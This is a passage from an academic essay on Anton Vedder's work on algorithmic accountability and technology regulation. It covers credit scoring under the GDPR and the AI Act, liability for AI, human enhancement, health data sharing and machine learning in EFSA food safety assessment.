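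Neither of the joint papers provides a test for telling fair from unfair differentiation. This is a serious gap, because lenders have to distinguish between applicants somehow, and lending to people who cannot repay also does harm. A footnote to the 2025 chapter offers one possible test, from Sandra Wachter, who argues that automated decisions should use information with a proven connection or an intuitive link to the matter in question. Missed payments would pass this test. Typing speed probably would not, because it has no intuitive link with repayment and a correlation alone would hardly count as a proven connection. If it did, the test would exclude very little.

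### The forum and its powers

Under the GDPR, a controller must answer mainly to the person whose data it processes, and also to the supervisory authorities. Lena can use both routes to challenge the decision to refuse her. But the other slow typists do not know that they form a group, and a bad credit score may also affect someone's chances outside lending. Vedder and Naudts fear that an authority responsible for one set of values would overlook such wider effects.

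Vedder and Naudts want controllers to consider, before using an algorithm, whether its use is desirable in the wider context. Because nobody can foresee every effect, they also want controllers to account for the algorithm's use afterwards, and they want oversight of industries that rely heavily on algorithms. For example, a supervisor could ask a credit agency after a year how many applicants it had excluded for slow typing, and whether the slow typists who did get loans had repaid them. Once the risks in a sector had become clear, legislators could create a specialised authority for it. Vedder and Naudts also see some use in sectoral codes of conduct, although the GDPR mentions consulting stakeholders about these codes only in its preamble.

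In 2018 Vedder proposed that those who control data processing should report to data authorities with a remit beyond personal data. These authorities would be "broadly composed", with representatives of companies and non-governmental organisations as well as ethicists and lawyers, who would help articulate moral and legal problems. The 2017 paper also proposed that technical experts take part in the exchange of knowledge.

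Vedder does not say who would appoint the members or what they could order. If they could only receive reports and deliberate, the agency could hear their criticism and keep using keystrokes. To help Lena, they would need the power to inspect the model, make the agency drop a factor and suspend the system in the meantime. But these powers would make the proposed membership harder to defend, because representatives of the agency's competitors might vote on its business. Vedder and Naudts acknowledge that involving many stakeholders can conflict with competition law and that some may refuse to cooperate. It would be better to let a broad group advise and leave binding orders to independent officials, whose decisions a court can review.

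Such officials could also examine what a company cannot safely publish. De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, concluded that full transparency is feasible only towards oversight bodies. Publishing everything could expose private data, damage a company's competitive position and let people game the system. If every applicant knew that the agency used keystrokes, for example, slow typists could practise.

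### Human rights law as the framework

McGregor, Murray and Ng (2019), in *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability*, agree that transparency is necessary but insufficient. They argue that international human rights law already supplies much of what is missing, including an agreed account of what counts as harm and obligations on states to prevent violations, supervise those who might commit them and provide remedies. In their view, these duties apply from the first idea for an algorithm to its use.

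This approach deals better with chains of decisions. A developer must assess the likely harm and specify how buyers may use the system, and buyers must make their own assessment and follow the specifications. The bank would be responsible if it used the score on people who had never borrowed after the agency had warned that it was unreliable for them. If the bank followed the instructions but the score was faulty, the agency would be responsible. McGregor and colleagues also want people to be able to bring a claim when they suspect, but cannot prove, that an algorithm has harmed them.

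They are also more definite than Vedder about oversight. For algorithms in public decision-making, they favour an independent body with a basis in legislation, sufficient resources and technical expertise. They judged that the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did not provide effective oversight because it could only advise. Vedder's authority would fail the same standard unless it received further powers.

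McGregor and colleagues criticise existing proposals for focusing on accountability after the fact, which Vedder and Naudts had defended. In practice the two positions are close, since both combine prior assessment with later monitoring. They differ more over unpredictability, which Vedder and Naudts treat mainly as a reason why prior assessment falls short. McGregor and colleagues argue that an organisation that uses an algorithm knowing it cannot predict the effects may have a heightened responsibility for them.

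Human rights law also prohibits arbitrary interference with rights. McGregor and colleagues infer that an algorithm may never be the sole basis for a decision on sentencing, bail or parole, because such decisions require reasons specific to the individual, while the algorithm's output is based on data about groups. This gives a legal basis to a complaint Vedder had made about group profiles. But McGregor and colleagues doubt that human involvement is always a real safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score whose weights were secret, as long as the score was not decisive. A judge may still hesitate to release someone the software has rated dangerous.

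The framework is less helpful to Lena. No human rights treaty gives her a right to a loan, and internationally, businesses face expectations rather than direct obligations. The main UN covenant on civil and political rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of "other status", but typing slowly is unlikely to count as one. Human rights law is therefore strongest where public authorities decide matters such as liberty or social security. A concept like unfair differentiation is still needed in private lending.

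### What later European law has changed

A case much like Lena's reached the EU Court of Justice from Germany. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a consumer who was refused credit because of a score from the agency SCHUFA and asked about the logic behind it. According to Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention*, SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that they will behave like the others in it. Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* explains that the Court held that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which lenders rely heavily. Otherwise the agency, which understood the score, would not have to explain it, and the lender would be unable to.

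This ruling removes part of the weakness that Vedder and Naudts saw in the word "solely". An agency cannot avoid Article 22 merely because a bank employee signs the refusal, but it may still avoid it if the bank treats the score as one factor among many.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court thus answered the question from 2017 in favour of substantive reasons. Lena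 should be able to learn that her typing lost her the loan, but the ruling does not settle whether a lender should refuse a loan on that basis.

The GDPR changes that the Commission proposed in November 2025 could weaken these gains, because they would make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The law firm Freshfields expects agreement on the package in the first half of 2027.

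Lending law comes closer to addressing fairness. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, lenders must assess consumers on relevant information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Keystrokes do not easily fit that description. Lenders may not use data from social networks, and consumers can ask for a human review of an automated assessment. The directive supports the view of Vedder and Naudts that some risks call for sector-specific rules.

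The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 27 will require banks to assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, including which groups it is likely to affect. They will also have to notify the authority of the results. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

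It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers most of the obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 27 but not Article 86. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are in Chapter III, so people may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

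The Act divides the work Vedder had in mind for his broadly composed authority between an advisory forum and national authorities. The forum includes representatives of industry, civil society and universities, but it cannot issue orders. The national authorities, which for banks are normally the financial supervisors, can make a company correct or withdraw a system. Naudts and Vedder are still dissatisfied, because the Act leaves AI providers and opaque standardisation bodies considerable power to decide what fairness means.

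### Responsibility and liability for AI systems

According to Vedder, the controller is accountable for an AI system. In the example, the agency must account for the score, and the bank for the cut-off and for its decision to rely on the score. This view concerns accountability and does not settle who must pay compensation. Vedder does not appear to have published anything on liability for autonomous systems. His 2001 proposal to borrow from strict liability concerned internet providers, and he has apparently not extended it to AI.

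In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in the same Cambridge handbook as the 2025 fairness chapter, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) reject the claim that autonomous systems necessarily create a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody is responsible for a machine's mistakes because nobody controls it. They compare the user of such a system with a driver who has epilepsy, knows that a seizure is possible and injures a cyclist during one. The driver could not control the car at that moment but is responsible for having taken the risk. They concede that there may be a gap if nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

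The bank has no such excuse, since it knows that any cut-off will exclude some people who would have repaid. Vedder's 2001 position also seems to excuse an organisation that could not have foreseen the harm. Lauwaert and Oimann add that a gap need not be a moral problem, since engineers can correct the system to prevent a repetition, and people can honour a victim without blaming anyone. But neither response compensates the victim, and Vedder considered compensation one of the purposes of holding organisations responsible.

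The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides for compensation without proof of fault, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It extends the definition of a product to software and AI systems, as Lexgo's *Artificial intelligence and product liability* explained when the directive was still a proposal. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

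The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes purely financial loss and discrimination. If a self-driving car with defective software injures Lena, she can claim compensation from the manufacturer. If a bank refuses her a loan because of a faulty credit score, she cannot use the directive, and she can claim damages under the GDPR only if she shows that the credit agency or the bank infringed it and that this caused her damage.

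## Regulating health data, human enhancement and food technology

Product liability and data protection law mostly help people after something has gone wrong, but legislators and regulators often have to deal with a technology before anyone knows how it will affect people. Between 2021 and 2023, Vedder and several co-authors examined four such cases: human enhancement, digital tools used during the COVID-19 pandemic, health data and food safety.

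### Human enhancement

A doctoral project that Anton Vedder lists for 2019 to 2023 examined mood enhancement, which would include a nasal spray sold to make healthy people more cheerful for a day. According to the project's description on researchportal.be, lawmakers often see an urgent need for an overarching legal framework.

In *Stepping Stones for a Legal Framework for Human Enhancement*, Erik Kamenjašević and Vedder (2021) argued that such a framework is worth pursuing because enhancement takes many forms and AI will probably add to them. They concluded that nobody is likely ever to complete it. In their subtitle, they described the path as more important than its destination, because they expected the attempt to be extremely useful in revealing gaps in existing legislation and overlaps between rules that may conflict.

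The spray may fall into such a gap. EU law treats a substance as a medicine if the seller presents it as a treatment for disease, or if it changes how the body works through a pharmacological effect. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice held that herbal mixtures containing synthetic cannabinoids were not medicines, because they had no health benefit and people took them only to get intoxicated. Whether the spray is a medicine may therefore depend on whether cheerfulness in a healthy person counts as a health benefit. It does if health means complete physical, mental and social well-being, as the World Health Organization defines it, but not if health is only the absence of disease. If the spray isn't a medicine, the company may be able to sell it without the clinical trials that medicines need. A headset that produced the same effect with an electric current through the skull would fall under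 the EU's medical device rules, which cover such equipment even if it has no medical purpose.

Overlapping rules are also a problem for the headset. The device rules require manufacturers to keep collecting safety data after a sale, while the GDPR requires them to collect no more personal data than they need. It is also unclear how strictly the law protects records of users' moods. Kamenjašević (2024) pointed out in *AI and human enhancement*, a lecture at KU Leuven, that the law does not explicitly recognise mood data as health data.

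In the lecture, Kamenjašević said that ethics provides a basis for law, guides its interpretation and can help people manage risks that no law covers yet. He advised legislators to examine one technology at a time and to consider ethical arguments, such as those about safety and justice, before objections that enhancement is unnatural or "playing god". He also recommended a ban on employers imposing mood enhancers, and clinical trials with healthy people, because users cannot give informed consent to risks that nobody has studied. His recommendations depend on knowing what counts as enhancement. He defines it as raising human capacities above normal levels, but what is normal varies with the context. *Defining Human Enhancement and Definitional Issues* (Kamenjašević, 2025) compares definitions from several disciplines before stipulating one.

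### Work and education during the pandemic

Vedder wrote *Digital Tools and COVID-19* (2021) with Anastasia Siapka, Ilaria Buri and Kamenjašević. They asked how the sudden introduction of digital tools in workplaces and education had affected the boundary between the public and private spheres. In their view, what people consider private depends at least partly on conventions and on social, political, economic and technological developments.

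Before 2020, for example, a student usually took exams in a hall, and nobody from the university saw her bedroom. During a lockdown she might have had to show the room to a webcam and let software record her for two hours. If privacy depended only on convention, a university could make this acceptable by continuing until students got used to it. The qualification "at least partly" matters because it leaves room for a standard that does not change with practice. The European Court of Human Rights applied such a standard in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), when it held that an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero.

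European authorities reached different conclusions about exam software. In 2020 an Amsterdam court allowed the University of Amsterdam to use it despite student councils' objections. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Bocconi University €200,000, partly for failing to inform students properly. The universities had chosen the software themselves, and the court and the authority judged those choices only afterwards.

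### A duty to share health data

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a common heart drug causes a rare liver disease in one in 2,000 patients. It has the records of 10,000 patients who took the drug, so it can expect to find about five cases. If it relies on consent under the GDPR, each patient must agree explicitly and freely, know what the research is for, and be able to withdraw later.

Vedder and Daniela Spajić (2023), in *Moral autonomy of patients and legal barriers to a possible duty*, asked whether patients could have a moral duty to share their data for healthcare, research and public health. Such a duty may seem to violate the ideal of personal autonomy on which the legal requirement of consent rests. They examined several ethical theories and concluded that consent, as the GDPR and a Council of Europe recommendation define it, is not essential from various ethical perspectives.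 The requirement still limits what a duty to share could achieve, and the other legal grounds for using health data also seem to hinder such a duty.

Respecting patients' autonomy need not mean asking their permission for every use of their data. For Kant, autonomous people govern themselves by moral principles, including duties to help others. A patient can therefore act autonomously by recognising a duty to share her records. That duty alone does not entitle the hospital to use them if she refuses, because many moral duties may not be enforced. The GDPR's right to refuse is thus compatible with a duty to share, although it leaves patients free to ignore that duty.

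Vedder's principle that "can" sometimes implies "ought" gives the duty only limited support, because one patient is rarely the only person who can help. If one patient refuses, the hospital still has 9,999 other records. But if 2,000 patients refuse, the expected number of cases falls from five to four, and if most of those who refuse belong to one ethnic group, the hospital may miss a danger specific to that group. An argument from fairness supports the duty better, because patients who benefit from research on other people's records have a reason to contribute their own.

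Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, challenges the common arguments for such a duty. One appeals to the duty to rescue someone in immediate danger. As *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* recounts, Müller replies that sharing data does not involve the direct obligation between persons that a rescue does. He also rejects the argument that sharing brings large benefits at low risk. The risk to patients depends on how well others secure the records and what they do with the results, which patients cannot control.

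In *Identification of Healthcare Rights to be allocated to the citizen*, a project report that Vedder reviewed, Brešić (2021) observed that people who use health technology do not always know which data they transmit or where these are stored. In her doctoral thesis, *Patient data sharing for the improvement of healthcare and medical research* (2023), she added that if patients had a duty to share their data, the hospital would have to pass the records on to researchers and other providers. Otherwise, the patients' contribution would serve little purpose.

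### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 requires hospitals and other holders of health data, instead of patients, to make the data available for *primary use*, the patient's own care, and for *secondary use*, such as research, policymaking and the development of medical products. A researcher must apply for a permit from a national *health data access body*, which decides whether to grant it. A researcher who receives a permit analyses the data in a secure environment and may take away only anonymous results.

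Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and they can change their minds later. In a talk reported by the University of Amsterdam (2024) while the law was still under negotiation, the health law scholar Corrette Ploem argued that patients should have as much say as possible and that legislation should clearly guarantee it. The original draft gave patients no say over the availability of their data, and the right to object came after pressure from the European Parliament and others.

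This system largely removes the obstacle that Vedder and Spajić found in consent, because the hospital in the example no longer has to ask 10,000 people. But it does not make sharing a duty, since patients may refuse for any reason. It also relies on patients knowing that they can refuse. The law comes closest to a duty in an exception that lets member states allow public bodies to use the data of people who have opted out. The use must serve certain important public purposes, and the bodies must be unable to obtain the data in time by other means. Vedder's principle supports this exception better than it supports a general duty, because here the missing records may really be necessary.

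The Regulation also bans some secondary uses, including using the data to exclude a person or group from insurance or to raise their premiums. In 1997, Vedder feared that Dutch health insurers would do this. The ban protects the residents of an unhealthy postal code better than the opt-out does, because individual refusals do not prevent group profiling.

Patients may also want a say in who receives permits. *Patients' knowledge, preferences, and perspectives about data protection and data control*, an exploratory survey, found that participants would likely share data with non-profit "data altruism" organisations if patient representatives took part in the organisations' decisions. The Commission's proposal required health data access bodies only to cooperate with such representatives. Two parliamentary committees wanted to give representatives seats in the bodies' decision-making structures,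 an arrangement that resembles Vedder's idea of broadly composed authorities.

The Regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025 and applies in general from 26 March 2027. The rules on secondary use, including the opt-out, apply from 26 March 2029 for most types of data and from 26 March 2031 for genetic data and some other types. Countries must start exchanging patient summaries and electronic prescriptions for primary use in 2029, and medical images, laboratory results and hospital discharge reports in 2031.

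### Machine learning in food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks of pesticides and other substances in food. Its assessors identify a hazard, determine which doses are harmful, estimate how much people consume and calculate the risk. In *Principle-based recommendations for big data and machine learning in food safety* (2021), Salvatore Sapienza and Vedder expected machine learning to affect every step. In an EFSA case study on pesticides and the thyroid, for example, probabilistic and deterministic models gave nearly identical forecasts of exposure.

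Since March 2021, EU law has required EFSA to publish more of the data behind its opinions, to increase public trust. But Sapienza and Vedder found no specific duty to publish the algorithms. Data protection law adds little, because it does not cover aggregated eating patterns, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when EFSA assesses a substance rather than a person.

Sapienza and Vedder therefore proposed the P-SAFETY model. Its principles are security, accountability, fairness, explainability and transparency, although the abstract lists safety in place of security. Privacy, the P, is a "meta-principle" that supports or limits the others. They took the principles from AI guidelines by EU institutions and public bodies in Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands. They set their selection criteria in advance to avoid an arbitrary choice, and kept the principles that had broad support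 and suited food safety.

Suppose a pesticide leaves 0.5 milligrams of residue in each kilogram of lentils, and the safe daily intake is 0.001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Someone who weighs 70 kilograms and eats 20 grams of lentils a day takes in 14% of the safe amount. A machine learning model then finds a group, mostly vegans, who weigh the same but eat 200 grams a day and take in 143%. If they are 20 of the 1,000 people in a dietary survey, the average intake is 17% of the safe amount, so the pesticide looks harmless.

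Fairness requires the assessors to consider these 20 people separately. Sapienza and Vedder favour equality among groups with different eating patterns, partly because diet can be a proxy for religion or ethnic origin and because legislation does not yet list grounds such as veganism. Their position extends Vedder and Naudts's notion of unfair differentiation to harm caused by overlooking a group.

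For security, EFSA must protect the survey and check that nobody has manipulated the residue data. Explainability requires that the assessors can understand the model's results. If they cannot tell why the model singled out these people, they should check the prediction with a comparable deterministic method, which here could be the simple multiplication above. Transparency means giving independent researchers the code, log files and performance scores as well as the data. But the survey records what each person ate on two separate days, along with age, weight and sometimes illnesses such as diabetes, so privacy limits which records EFSA may release.

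Accountability is the hardest principle to satisfy. Good data and working software can still produce a wrong prediction, and Sapienza and Vedder fear that nobody would then be liable, because the EU courts do not review EFSA's scientific opinions. *Risk managers*, chiefly the European Commission, make the final decision about the pesticide. Courts can review that decision, but they give the Commission wide discretion on complex scientific questions.

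### From principles to enforceable rules

In all four papers, Vedder and his co-authors look for places where existing rules or concepts do not fit a new practice. The papers use ethics in different ways. Sapienza and Vedder adopt what Floridi calls *soft ethics*, which concerns what people ought to do beyond what the law requires. Vedder and Spajić come closer to Floridi's *hard ethics*, which challenges the law itself. The papers do not share a procedure for deciding what to do after finding a gap or conflict.

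A regulator may reasonably object that this gives it little to enforce, since it cannot easily fine a company for being insufficiently fair and the P-SAFETY principles are not ranked. Sapienza and Vedder decline to offer technical recommendations or draft legislation because, as Mittelstadt argued in 2019, nobody has a proven method for putting principles into practice. They suggest that legislation and codes of conduct could be combined later, which leaves the enforcement problem unsolved for now.

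Their better reply is that risk managers should count a model's opacity as part of the scientific uncertainty about a substance. EU food law already contains the *precautionary principle*, which allows provisional restrictions when an assessment has identified possible harm but the science remains uncertain. If the model warned of a danger to vegans and the assessors could neither explain nor rule out the result, the Commission could restrict the pesticide while EFSA investigated. The principle of explainability would then have a legal effect without new legislation.

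This solution is limited because the precautionary principle applies only once an assessment has identified possible harm. If an opaque model wrongly showed no danger, the principle would not apply, so the check with a second method becomes more important. The solution also depends on an existing legal rule for handling uncertainty. For the mood spray, medicines law could provide one by requiring the company to prove its product is safe, but only if the spray counts as a medicine.
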